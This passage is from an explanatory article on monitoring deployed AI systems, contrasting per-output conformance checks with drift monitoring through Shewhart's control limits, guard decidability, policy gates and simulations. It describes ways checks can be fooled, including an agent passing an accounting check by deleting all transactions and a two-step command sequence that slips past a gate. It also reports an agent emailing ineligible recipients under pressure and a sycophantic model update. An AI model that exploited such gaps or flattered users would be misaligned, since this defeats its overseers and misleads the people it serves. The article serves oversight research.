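# Checking each output and monitoring drift over time in deployed AI systems

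## Whether an output is allowed and whether a system has changed

Operators of a deployed AI system can oversee it in two ways. They can check each output against approved rules before releasing it, which establishes whether that output is allowed. They can also track how outputs change over weeks and months, which establishes whether the system still behaves as it did when it was approved. Practitioners often call both "monitoring", although a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Factory engineers faced the same problem in the 1920s, when they learned to judge a machine separately from the parts it made.

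Suppose a bank runs an assistant that recommends savings accounts, and the bank's rules let the assistant recommend either account A or account B to any customer. In tests before approval, the assistant recommended each about half the time. Some months later, it recommends A 70% of the time, though nobody at the bank asked for the change. A program checks every recommendation before the customer sees it, and every recommendation passes because the rules allow both accounts.

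The change may be harmless if the two accounts suit customers equally well. But if A pays less interest or earns the bank a larger fee, about one customer in five now gets a worse recommendation than the approved assistant would have given, and the bank's records show no failures.

### Terms

An *output* is one thing the system produces or does, such as a reply, a document, a decision or a tool call (a command sent to other software, such as one to open an account). For the bank, an output is one recommendation. The *authorised policy* is the set of written rules, approved by whoever is responsible, that say which outputs are allowed. The bank's policy allows only A and B, and has no rule about their proportions. The bank could add one, for example that A must make up between 45% and 55% of recommendations, but no single recommendation could satisfy or break that rule.

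A *conformance check* is a procedure that takes one output and its immediate context and returns pass or fail under the authorised policy. Here the context might be the customer's question and age. The bank's check is *synchronous*, meaning it runs before the output takes effect, so the bank can stop a failing recommendation before anyone acts on it. How reliable a pass is depends on the rule. A program can always decide correctly whether a recommendation names A or B, but it is much harder to compute whether the advice is suitable.

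*Drift* is a change over time in the distribution of a system's outputs, away from a baseline, that nobody authorised. The *baseline* is the record or distribution of behaviour against which people compare later behaviour, in this case the even split at approval. A *drift monitor* is a procedure that reads many outputs over time and raises an alarm when they depart from the baseline. The bank's monitor could simply count As and Bs each week. It needs a large number of recommendations, because an assistant that still splits evenly will produce seven or more As in ten about one time in six, but will practically never produce 700 in a thousand. Many customers will therefore have received their recommendation before any alarm sounds.

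Someone also has to decide how large a departure from the baseline should raise an alarm. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for applying policies to the sequence of steps an AI agent takes, identifies the need for both a baseline and a criterion for when drift is serious enough to concern those who govern the system. In the bank's case, a move to 52% probably doesn't warrant an alarm. Whether a move to 58% does depends on how much the difference between the accounts costs customers, so a statistician cannot decide it alone.

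A simple count may not reveal drift. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes an imagined emergency in which one AI agent grades damage from drone pictures. Over several hours, its grades move away from those human assessors would give, while its reported confidence stays high. Every action it takes may still be permitted. The paper proposes comparing the agent with its own earlier baseline, passing the waiting assessments to a backup agent, and having people review the reports from the affected hours.

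### What drift is not

A single bad output is not drift. If the assistant once recommends account C, which the bank has withdrawn, the check blocks that recommendation, and the next thousand may split evenly as before. A fault can also persist without drift. If the assistant recommended C in one of every hundred conversations during testing and still does, a monitor that compares this month with the approval period will not raise an alarm, however long the fault lasts.

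A change in the customers is harder to tell apart from drift, because both can produce the same totals. Suppose that at approval, half the customers wanted instant access to their money and half were willing to lock it away. The assistant recommended A to 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, or 50% overall. The table compares that starting point with three later months.

| | Customers wanting instant access | A recommended to them | A recommended to the rest | A overall |
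|---|---|---|---|---|
| At approval | 1/2 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| New mix of customers, same assistant | 5/6 | 80% | 20% | 70% |
| Same mix of customers, changed assistant | 1/2 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Both have changed | 5/6 | 60% | 0% | 50% |

A monitor that tracks only the last column raises the same alarm whether the customers or the assistant changed, and raises none when the two changes cancel out. The bank therefore has to compare what the assistant recommends now to customers of a given kind with what it recommended to that kind of customer at approval. From here on, "drift" at the bank means a change between those two. Other writers use the word more widely. In machine learning, "data drift" usually means a change in a system's inputs, which is the second row of the table.

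The customers may also change because of the assistant. If people learn that it favours A whenever they mention quick withdrawals, more of them may do so. Comparisons within groups then cannot fully separate the two influences, because the groups themselves depend on the system's past behaviour.

A change that somebody authorised is not drift either. Perhaps the bank cut the interest on B in March, and its product committee approved a new instruction to favour A. The count of recommendations would look the same as if the system had drifted, so the bank can only show that a responsible person decided on the change if it kept a record of the decision. Such records are easy to neglect. *KYA* (2026), a design for a trust layer around autonomous systems, gives the example of a one-line edit to a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. The edit changes the agent's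 behaviour, but tools that only observe behaviour do not record the edit itself. The design takes digital fingerprints of 18 settings, including the prompt, the tools and the choice of model, so that a reviewer can see what changed and when.

The bank's assistant could change even if the bank edited nothing, so a complete record of the bank's own settings would not capture every change. *KYA* leaves three such sources of change outside its detector: a provider may alter the behaviour of the model it supplies, the tools an agent calls may change, and the documents it retrieves information from may change.

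### Tolerance limits and control limits

The industrial version of the problem comes from Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories. *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits him with first applying then-new statistical methods to quality control and dates the first sketch of a modern control chart to his memorandum of 16 May 1924.

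*Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (Shewhart, 1939) traces three stages in how manufacturers judged parts. In the late eighteenth century, the makers of interchangeable parts tried to produce exact dimensions, which was expensive and ultimately impossible. By about 1840 they had settled for a "go" gauge, which guaranteed that a shaft would fit into its bearing but not that the fit would be snug. From about 1870 they used "go, no-go" gauges, which set upper and lower limits, called *tolerance limits*. Whether a part conforms to the specification depends only on whether it falls within these limits, not on the other parts made that day.

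Shewhart added a narrower pair of limits, usually inside the tolerance limits, which he called action or *control limits*. When a measurement falls outside them, an engineer should look for a cause in the manufacturing process, even if the part, as Shewhart says explicitly, still conforms. Engineers use tolerance limits to sort finished parts, and control limits to decide when to examine the process so that later parts will be good.

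The two judgments can differ widely. In an invented example, a shaft should measure 10 mm in diameter, with tolerance limits at 9.94 and 10.06 mm. The diameters of the lathe's shafts are normally distributed around 10 mm with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, and the engineer sets control limits three standard deviations either side, at 9.97 and 10.03 mm. By chance alone, about one shaft in 370 falls outside the control limits. If the cutting tool wears and the average rises to 10.02 mm, about one shaft in six will exceed 10.03 mm, so the engineer will soon have a signal. But only about three in 100,000 will exceed 10.06 mm, so an inspector who measures several hundred shafts that day will very probably, and correctly, pass them all.

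The bank's conformance check corresponds to the tolerance limits, and its drift monitor corresponds to the control limits. The NIST handbook defines "out of control" as rejecting the assumption that current data come from the same population as the data used to set the original limits. "In control" therefore means only that the process is predictable. A lathe that consistently makes shafts too thick can be in control, and so can an assistant that consistently recommends a withdrawn account.

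The order of measurements carries information that the individual values lack. Shewhart lists nine measurements of the density of oxygen, between 1.42891 and 1.42900, from lowest to highest. Anyone told that they arrived in that order would suspect that something was pushing the readings up. He then gives the order in which they actually arrived, which looks random. Both lists contain the same nine values, so inspecting them one by one could not reveal the difference. Shewhart therefore held that inspectors must examine objects in a sequence tied to the production process, as well as individually.

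The comparison with AI has limits. A bank can run a program over every recommendation, but Shewhart could not test every fuse, because measuring how long a fuse takes to blow destroys it. A more serious difference is that the bank may lack a stable baseline. Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, called a phenomenon controlled when past experience lets people predict, within limits, how it will vary. He later reported that such stability is rare in physics and engineering, and that manufacturers usually reach it only by tracking down causes of variation one by one. An assistant's customers change with the seasons and the news, so a bank that records one month of behaviour at approval cannot be sure that the month was typical. A paragraph of advice also has no obvious single number to plot, comparable to a shaft's diameter.

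### The wider field of post-deployment monitoring

Conformance checks and drift monitors make up only part of what people watch in a deployed system. The broadest recent survey is NIST AI 800-4, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, held three workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the papers yielded excerpts for the same scheme. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

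- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended
- operational: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: whether it is transparent to people and of high quality
- security: whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it adheres to relevant laws, standards and controls
- large-scale impacts: whether its wide downstream effects promote human flourishing

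The bank's conformance check fits best under compliance and its drift monitor under functionality, though Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For compliance, the difficulties participants reported were mostly about what to monitor for, including how to keep up with changing rules across jurisdictions. For functionality, they struggled more with how to monitor than what to monitor for. Rao and colleagues describe detecting drift as a known obstacle and setting baselines and thresholds as a neglected area. Participants also wanted to know what to do once a monitor had found an anomaly.

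The publication describes best practices, validated methods and common terminology as "nascent". Its announcement, NIST's *New Report*, calls monitoring in the AI sector "a vast and fragmented space". Both judgments rest on what practitioners said and wrote. The organisers did not record the workshops and worked from notes and shared documents, and the literature review stopped in June 2025. The attendance is also slightly uncertain, since the text gives a total of over 250 but the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The survey is good evidence of what people in the field found difficult in 2025, but it did not measure how often deployed systems drift or how often anyone notices the drift.

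Under large-scale impacts, Rao and colleagues record a difficulty that applies directly to the bank. Many organisations learn of harm through incident reports, but Paeth and others, whom Rao and colleagues quote, ask how such reports can capture harm spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". A customer who was recommended A has nothing to report, because A was an allowed answer and half of all customers received it when the assistant was new. Nobody, including the bank, can identify the customers who would have heard about B instead.

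## What a check on a single output can guarantee

A conformance check can stop a forbidden recommendation before anyone sees it, but it cannot identify the customers whom drift has affected. A program can enforce only some rules without error, no matter how well it is built. Even when it applies a rule perfectly, it will return the wrong verdict if it receives the wrong information.

### The steps of a check

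Suppose the bank now lets its assistant open accounts as well as recommend them, and adds a rule that only adults may open account B. A customer asks for B, and the assistant proposes to open it.

The checking program first puts the proposal into a fixed form, such as a record with fields for the action, the account and the customer number. Free text is hard to check because people and models can word the same thing in many ways. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026) built a checker for the plans that language models draft for security analysts responding to cyberattacks. It accepts only a list of action names in a standard format. It discards and logs anything outside a catalogue of five actions, which include isolating a computer and restoring one.

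Next, the program binds the context to the proposal. It adds the facts the rule depends on, here the customer's age and the current policy version, and confirms that they belong to this customer and this request. *Beyond Policy Engines* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the same requirement for software that authorises actions. Approval of one request must not authorise a different request, or the same request after the relevant facts have changed.

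The check also depends on where each fact comes from. If the assistant fills in the customer's age, its mistake can turn a fail into a pass. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call such a check *self-attested*, because the thing being judged controls the value that the check reads. The bank should take the age from its own records.

The program then evaluates the rule, in this case by comparing the age with 18. The rules in SOCpilot are only slightly more complex. They can require an action in certain circumstances, one action before another, or recorded approval for an action. For example, one rule requires analysts to collect forensic evidence from a computer before restoring it, because restoring it may destroy the evidence.

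Finally, the program releases the output, blocks it or escalates it to a person. *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) describes one such program, which checks the commands an AI agent proposes to run and returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY. SOCpilot's checker can also repair a plan by inserting a missing step or removing an unapproved one.

Escalation is useful when the program lacks a fact it needs, such as the customer's age, but a program can easily escalate too often. Jing's gate returned ASK for comment lines, which do nothing, and for other text that a script generator had wrapped around each command. Stopping every script that received an ASK stopped all eight harmless scripts in his test set. When he removed the wrapping before the check, the same strict setting stopped none of them.

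### Rule engines and model judges

Barbieri and colleagues considered three ways to make a model's plans comply with policy: including the policy in the model's prompt, asking a second language model to judge each plan, or writing a rule engine, which applies explicit rules and always returns the same verdict for the same input. They rejected prompting alone because it leaves no repeatable audit trail and its effect can change when the provider updates the model. A model judge would give a separate verdict, but that verdict could vary between runs, and someone would have to audit the judge. A rule engine records which rule each plan broke, and its behaviour changes only when someone edits the rules.

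A classifier, a statistical model trained on labelled examples, falls in between. It can return the same score for the same text every time, but the score doesn't identify a rule that the text broke, and someone has to choose the score at which to block the text.

Barbieri and colleagues tested the effect of putting policy rules in the prompt, using 200 closed incidents from the security team of a financial-sector organisation. They asked two models to plan a response to each incident, once with the rules in the prompt and once without. With the rules in the prompt, the share of plans that broke a rule fell from 54% to 47% for GPT-5.2 but rose from 36% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Barbieri and colleagues do not explain the rise. Across all 800 plans, the rule engine removed 466 actions that lacked approval, 431 of which were proposals to restore a computer.

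This is good evidence against relying on a prompt, but weaker evidence for the rule engine. The engine defined the violations it removed, so its success was guaranteed. Barbieri and colleagues also report that no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken. But the analysts' records contained no restorations, so removing 431 restorations from the plans could not have affected that result. Only two of the four rules applied, and both concerned approval. The released data contained no approval logs, and the finding that the analysts complied in all 200 cases depends on approvals that the researchers inferred from the type of task. The researchers also argue against using a model judge, but they did not test one.

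Jing roughly compared his gate with three language models. He sent the models test commands through a third-party service and recorded whether each model would execute the command, ask a person or refuse. For 99 commands that the gate denies, the three models' usual answer was to execute immediately on 24%, 4% and 53% of them, respectively. They mostly asked a person about the rest. Jing chose those 99 commands because the gate had given the expected verdict on them, so the comparison could not have favored the models over the gate. He also could not confirm which models had answered.

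Some requirements, such as that advice be courteous, are hard to turn into rules. The bank could then check outputs with both a rule engine and a model judge, and release only those that pass both. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge in this way cannot increase *false accepts*, meaning bad outputs that the check passes. Any bad output that passes both must have passed the rule engine, so it would have got through without the judge too. This is true no matter how poor the judge is, even if an attacker has learned to manipulate it. But the judge may add *false rejects*, meaning good outputs that the check blocks.

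### Decidability and the guard theorem

A rule is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct yes or no answer. Whether a text contains a phrase from a fixed list is decidable, because a program can search the whole text for each phrase. The standard example of an undecidable question is the halting problem, which is to determine from a program's code whether it will eventually stop. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program.

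Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply this distinction to language models. They treat a policy as a fixed set of forbidden strings of text. A *guard* is a program that takes a prompt and an output and always halts with a verdict of block or pass. It is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output that the model can produce and passes every permitted one. It is easy to do one or the other, by blocking everything or passing everything. Their central theorem concerns doing both:

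*If a model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable.*

If the policy is decidable, some algorithm can determine whether any given output is forbidden, and the guard can run that algorithm.

For the other direction, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any string *w*. An exact guard only has to be right about outputs that the model can give in response to the prompt in question, so we first need a prompt that can lead to *w*. A program can find one by trying prompts and random seeds in a fixed order until the model outputs *w*. The search must end because the model can produce every string. The program then gives the guard that prompt and *w*, and the guard blocks *w* if the policy forbids it and passes *w* otherwise. The search and the guard together therefore form an algorithm that decides the policy. If no such algorithm exists, there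 can be no exact guard.

When a policy is undecidable, every guard, including a language model, is wrong about infinitely many outputs. If a guard were wrong about only finitely many, an engineer could list them and reverse its verdict on each, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that blocks every forbidden output must therefore also block infinitely many permitted ones.

The paper is a version 0.1 preprint dated 5 November 2026, but the proof is short enough for readers to check themselves. Amer and colleagues present their results as consequences of older theorems by Turing, Kurt Gödel and Henry Rice, and note that several are close to known results.

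### What the theorem leaves open

Deployed models do not produce every string. If outputs have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and a table with the correct verdict for each would be an exact guard, though it could be far too large to build. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible outputs of exactly 1,000 tokens. For an undecidable policy, no single procedure can construct the right guard for every length limit. But as Amer and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that any particular system lacks a practical exact guard.

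A guard can also be wrong about infinitely many outputs and still rarely make a mistake in use. For any model, some finite set of outputs accounts for more than 99.9% of what it produces. A guard could pass only the permitted outputs in that set, so it would never release a forbidden output and would block a permitted one less than 0.1% of the time. Because such a guard exists, the theorem sets no minimum error rate, though building the guard would require the correct verdict for every output in the set.

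A low average error rate is less reassuring when someone is trying to defeat the guard. Suppose one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets a forbidden output past the guard half the time, and each success causes at least £1 million of damage. The expected loss is at least £50 per use, even if ordinary customers never encounter an error.

For some rules, the bank doesn't have to judge text at all. Suppose the assistant writes programs, and the bank forbids any program that deletes customer records. No algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will delete a record. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then deletes a record. The program deletes the record only if the computation halts, so an algorithm that could always determine whether a program deletes records would also solve the halting problem.

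But the bank can run the program and stop it when it attempts a deletion. Amer and colleagues call a program that does this a *monitor*. Unlike a drift monitor, it checks one action at a time and can block that action. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. A list of forbidden actions meets that condition. The monitor must be able to observe every action and stop it before it takes effect. It has no advantage over a guard if the harm lies in a text that the program delivers to someone, because both must judge the text before delivery.

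### Which rules a program can decide

The table applies these results to rules that a bank might want.

| Rule | Decidable? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment above £500 | Yes | The amount is in a numeric field |
| No phrase from a fixed list | Yes | The rule covers exact wordings, so a paraphrase passes |
| Every account opening includes a customer number | Yes | The rule requires a number, not the right number |
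| No false statement of whole-number arithmetic | No | The model can produce every statement that uses addition and multiplication |
| No program that deletes records | No | Programs may run for an unlimited time |
| No message that leads its reader to cause harm | No | The reader can carry out any program exactly, with unlimited time and memory |

The "no" answers depend on idealisations that often fail in practice. An algorithm can decide which statements are true if they use only addition. If every program halts within a number of steps that can be computed from its text, a guard can run each one in isolation and see what it does. The last row doesn't show that harmful persuasion is undecidable, because no human reader can follow arbitrarily long instructions without error. Amer and colleagues say the result "is not a theorem about persuasion".

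Rules about truth can also be simple. For example, the bank can compare any interest rate the assistant quotes with its own table of rates. "Recommend only suitable accounts" is harder to check because nobody has specified which recommendations it forbids. The bank could replace it with a decidable rule, such as "Don't recommend a fixed-term account to anyone who needs the money within a month." A program could enforce that rule exactly, but some unsuitable recommendations would still pass, and the split between A and B could still drift.

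### Correct rules and wrong inputs

A decidable rule can be checked correctly, but the bank's check may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that two separately written programs both failed to enforce one of the simplest kinds of rule, that a field must be present. The programs checked requests to make a payment or remove a member from a group. Every request had to include a field called target_member, which could be empty for a payment. When a reviewer deleted the field from an otherwise valid payment request, one program still returned ADMIT and the other PERMIT. Both used a Python command that returns the same value whether a field is empty or missing.

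The harm may have been small, since a payment has no use for the field. But 144 earlier test comparisons of the programs had not revealed the fault, and it was still unfixed when the paper appeared. The test used a simulated response from the policy engine, the component that evaluates the rules, so it shows a defect in the checks around the engine, not in a real engine.

An engine can also answer correctly after receiving only some of the rules. Wang and colleagues describe an action that needs permission under two policies, where the first allows it and the second forbids it. If another component loads only the first policy, the engine will correctly report that this policy allows the action. The same thing could happen at the bank if an account opening had to satisfy both the product rules and the money-laundering rules, and a software update stopped loading the money-laundering rules.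 To catch the omission, the bank needs a separate list of the policies that each action requires. If that list omits the same policy, checking against it won't reveal the problem.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found a related fault in programs that check the work of AI agents. One program tested whether a set of financial accounts balanced and whether every transaction had a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, because empty accounts balance and contain nothing uncategorised. Another program looked for invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to series of law reports on its reference list, so a document citing an invented case in an unlisted series passed. They call such checks *vacuous* because they pass when there is nothing to check. They found 47 in their own published code, which had already passed review. They repaired the accounts check by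 listing the original transactions and requiring all of them to remain.

After the repairs, they tested the checks on 209 deliberately damaged outputs, and none passed. They then damaged outputs in new ways, leaving the checks unchanged, and 23.3% passed. The perfect result had reflected the kinds of damage they had already used to find and fix faults in the checks. An operator who reads that a check has a low false-accept rate therefore needs to know which kinds of failure the testers tried.

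### How one gate performed

Jing's study tests a rule-based gate that turns each proposed command into a structured record of the operation, the files it would affect, the protected or unprotected areas those files belong to, and the program that would run. The gate then applies seven rules. It returned the expected verdict every time in two rounds on a fixed set of 61 test cases.

A perfect score can mean that the tests are too easy, so Jing also made 50 versions of the gate, each with a deliberate change to its logic. His tests detected 46 of them. One undetected version mishandled declared file paths that pass through a symbolic link (a file that points to another location), and no test contained such a path.

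He then ran 65 scripts on a test machine. Without the gate, 25 of them had effects that the policy forbids. The gate prevented all of these effects and still let all eight harmless scripts run. When he replaced the gate with AppArmor, a Linux security feature, and gave it the same policy, eight of the 25 forbidden effects still occurred.

The gate did less well on commands that Jing had translated from an earlier set of Windows tests. Of 216 commands, it allowed 30 that it should have stopped according to the original tests. He traced 20 of these to the translation. In 11 cases, the translated tests left out the document or script that hid the attack, and in nine, the command pointed to the wrong files. The other ten came from differences in how the two systems protect files, and he considers only those possible blind spots in the gate.

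Several failures occurred before the gate had applied any rule. A script with broken syntax produced an empty list of files, so the gate had nothing to deny and let the script through. In another case, an extra space after a file name prevented the program from recognising which file a command would delete. A broad rule happened to catch this command because it sent every command without a recognised file to a person. When Jing relaxed that rule to reduce unnecessary questions, the gate allowed the deletion, and he had to add another safeguard.

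All of these tests are small, and the same person wrote the gate, most of the test cases and the altered versions, so the tests may miss problems that he also overlooked in the gate. The gate covers only files and programs, and can't assess what a network request will do. It also checks each command separately. If an agent uses one command to change where the computer looks for programs, then a second to run what appears to be a familiar program, the gate doesn't take the first into account when it checks the second. Doing that would require a rule with memory.

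## Why a system can drift while every output passes

Like Jing's gate, the bank's check evaluates one output at a time, so its results are the same whether the assistant recommends A to half the bank's customers or to 70% of them. No statistical method can detect the difference from those results, but counting the recommendations would reveal it.

### The argument from equal verdicts

Suppose the bank stores its check's verdicts but discards the recommendations. In the month after approval, the assistant makes 1,000 recommendations, about 500 of them for A, and the log contains 1,000 passes. In a later month it recommends A about 700 times, and the log again contains 1,000 passes. Apart from their dates, the two logs are identical, so an analyst can't tell from them that the recommendations have changed.

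Let *S* be the set of outputs that the authorised policy permits. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the distribution of outputs at approval and *P*<sub>1</sub> their distribution now. A test takes the verdicts on *n* outputs and either raises an alarm or does not.

*If all outputs under both P<sub>0</sub> and P<sub>1</sub> lie in S, a test that reads only verdicts is exactly as likely to raise an alarm under P<sub>1</sub> as under P<sub>0</sub>.*

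The test's probability of raising an alarm depends only on the list of verdicts it receives, and under either distribution that list is *n* passes. An alarm under *P*<sub>0</sub> is a false alarm, so the chance of detecting the drift equals the chance of a false alarm. If the bank accepts a false alarm in one month out of 100, it has a 1 in 100 chance of detecting the drift in any given month. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help, because a longer list of passes is also the same under both distributions. Recording each customer's question beside the verdict doesn't help either, because the answer to every question passes in both months.

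The recommendations themselves are far more informative. Suppose the bank raises an alarm whenever A accounts for at least 550 of a month's 1,000 recommendations. An assistant that still recommends A half the time will trigger the alarm in fewer than one in 1,000 months, while one that recommends A 70% of the time will almost always trigger it.

The argument also holds when some outputs fail, as long as the drift doesn't change the failure rate. Suppose the assistant proposes the withdrawn account C in 1% of conversations both before and after the drift, and the conversations are independent. Any particular list of *n* verdicts with *k* blocks then has the same probability in both periods, 0.01<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.99<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, so the verdicts still give no evidence of the drift.

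*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) simulates agents that choose among eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In the drifting runs, choices shift among the seven permitted kinds for 70 steps before prohibited actions become more common. One monitor counted prohibited actions, and another compared the whole distribution of actions with the expected one. Both read 400 decisions at each step, with alarm thresholds that kept false alarms to 5% or less. The distribution monitor raised its alarm a median of 65 steps before prohibited actions passed the violation threshold of 10%. The monitor that counted prohibited actions gave 12 steps' warning.

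The researchers chose how long the harmless-looking stage would last, so the size of the advantage reflects their design. They say the result does not show a general superiority. But it does show that the counting monitor was late because nothing it counted had changed for 70 steps.

Operators can even hide drift accidentally by keeping a total constant. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) gives an example in which a fraud model's decisions drift, and its operators reset the threshold for declining a transaction so that the model still declines 12.5% of transactions overall. Average fraud loss per transaction rises only from 0.023 to 0.024, which is within the ordinary variation between batches. Someone who watches either figure will probably conclude that the model is stable.

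### The input to the check

The bank's check applies its simple rule perfectly, but it cannot compute the share of As because it receives one recommendation at a time and keeps no record. An algorithm that receives the whole log can compute that share exactly, so the obstacle in these cases isn't decidability. The guard theorem of Amer and colleagues, by contrast, concerns rules that no algorithm can apply without error.

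A check may also miss a breach because it lacks a fact needed to judge a single output, and this problem calls for a different remedy. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small asset management firm in Hong Kong whose AI agent emails quarterly reports to clients. In one version of the data, only 14 of the firm's 415 contacts were eligible to receive the reports. A simulated manager then sent six messages pressing the agent to reach more people. The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when its instructions stated who was eligible, and in 13 of 15 when they did not.

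A check that reads only the text of an email could pass every message, because the text doesn't show whether the recipient has consented to marketing. Voroshilov found that comparing each proposed action with the authorised purpose just before the agent took it was enough to prevent all unlawful contact. Although he calls the agent's behaviour "intent drift", a check on one output at a time could stop it once the check had the right information. At the bank, by contrast, no further fact about a single recommendation would reveal the move to 70%.

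### Block rates and margins

A change in how often outputs fail the check is evidence of drift. If the bank's check used to block 1% of recommendations and now blocks 3%, the assistant or its customers have probably changed. But an analyst who compares those rates is already monitoring over time, using data from the conformance check.

Marcelo Fernandez's *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for approving or denying the actions of AI agents, includes a monitor that calculates how often the rules intervened in the last *N* decisions. It flags a rate that is below a set threshold or falling towards zero. A low rate can mean that agents are behaving well, or that something earlier in the process has stopped sending the cases the rules were written for. The monitor runs separately from the component that approves actions and never alters its decisions.

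Block rates can be a slow way to find drift. Suppose the move from 50% to 70% A also raises the block rate from 1% to 1.1%. The bank would need roughly 63,000 verdicts to detect that rise four times out of five, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It would need only about 40 recommendations to detect the move toward A as reliably.

Measuring each output's margin, meaning how far it is from breaking a rule, is sometimes more useful. If the bank limits payments to £500 and the average payment climbs from £200 to £450, every payment can still pass while the average gap to the limit shrinks. An analyst who monitors that gap each week may notice the trend before any payment fails. This method works only for rules that have a margin. In the bank's main problem, recommending A is no closer to a violation than recommending B, so the analyst can plot only the recommendations themselves.

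Drift monitors also miss changes in anything they don't track. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but has begun to approve them for different reasons, which an attacker might exploit. A monitor that only counts approvals will miss this change. The paper therefore proposes also comparing the agent's written reasoning over time, though it treats that reasoning as an imperfect guide to how the agent reached its decision. If every applicant so far would still get the same answer, the outputs have not drifted, but the new reasons could lead to different decisions on future applications.

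### Drift needs discretion

The bank could tighten its policy to allow only one answer to each question. Then the assistant could not change its answers without failing the check.

A system can drift while every output passes only if it has *discretion*, meaning that the policy permits more than one output for some input. For an input *x*, let *S*(*x*) be the set of outputs that the policy permits. If *S*(*x*) contains one output and every output passes, the system gives that output every time, so its behaviour on *x* cannot drift. If *S*(*x*) contains two, the system can move from always giving one to always giving the other without any output failing.

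A stricter rule would make the assistant less useful. The bank might require it to recommend A to everyone who wants instant access to their money and B to everyone else. At approval, the assistant departed from that rule for 20% of customers in each group. Some of those departures may have been mistakes, but others may have reflected something a customer said about a planned house purchase or an existing account, and the new rule would block both kinds. The bank would also have little reason to use a language model for the choice, because a two-line program could make it.

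Tightening only part of a policy still lets outputs drift wherever the assistant has some freedom. If the bank fixes the choice of account but lets the assistant explain it in its own words, the assistant might mention the withdrawal fee less often over time. The bank can require every explanation to mention the fee, but the assistant might then move it from the first sentence to the last. To remove all discretion from free text, the bank would have to approve one exact wording for each question. A cap on the share of recommendations for A would preserve more freedom, but whether a recommendation passed would then depend on earlier ones.

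General principles leave much more room than the bank's rule does. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *alignment discretion* for the latitude that people or programs have when they judge which of two model outputs is better. In one of its examples, a user reports feeling tired and having trouble concentrating. A model might list possible illnesses, send the user to a doctor or offer reassurance, depending on how much weight it gives to accuracy, referral to experts and reducing anxiety. A health assistant could move from mostly referring such users to mostly reassuring them, and a reviewer could cite an approved principle in support of each reply.

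Buyl and colleagues measured this latitude in two collections of human judgments that developers use to train models. A judge has legitimate discretion only when the relevant principles conflict or none is decisive. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses the study, reports that a large portion of the examples fell into one of these two cases. It adds that people sometimes disagreed even when the principles clearly favoured one answer, so written principles can differ from those that people apply. The study is good evidence that principles leave room for drift, but it cannot show how often deployed systems drift in this way because it examined judgments about training data.

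A policy can also leave discretion that its writers did not expect. In another simulation by de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, 200 programs decide on credit applications. A check requires each program to treat applicants with the same score alike, but does not restrict how cautious the score should be. The researchers describe such a score as an estimate of creditworthiness minus a penalty, *λs*, where *s* is the uncertainty of the estimate and *λ* is the program's caution. People with short credit histories have a larger *s*. For two applicants with uncertainties of 0.30 and 0.65, raising *λ* from 0.3 to 1 increases the difference between their penalties from about 0.11 to 0.35.

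The two groups in the simulation were equally creditworthy, but the difference between their approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 as the programs became more cautious over 400 steps. The check recorded no violations. The researchers programmed the increase in caution, so the result shows only that such a change is possible and doesn't estimate how often it happens in lending.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, comes close to this pattern. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users more, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the test results before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had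 no release test for sycophancy. The company completed the release on 25 April, spent two days watching early use and began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The match is imperfect because OpenAI's written rules for its models discourage sycophancy, so a sufficiently good check might have failed many of the replies. OpenAI also released the update deliberately, though it did not intend this effect, and the tests it describes assessed the model before release rather than each reply. The case still shows that a change in tone can pass every test that was not designed to measure tone.

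### Fernandez's theorem

Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, argues formally that enforcement cannot reveal drift. He considers an agent that its operator authorises once, before it acts. A *trace*, *τ*, is a sequence of the agent's actions, such as tool calls. The *admissible behaviour space*, *A*<sub>0</sub>, is the set of traces that fit what the operator authorised. The *enforcement signal*, *g*, is 1 if a trace contains a violation and 0 otherwise.

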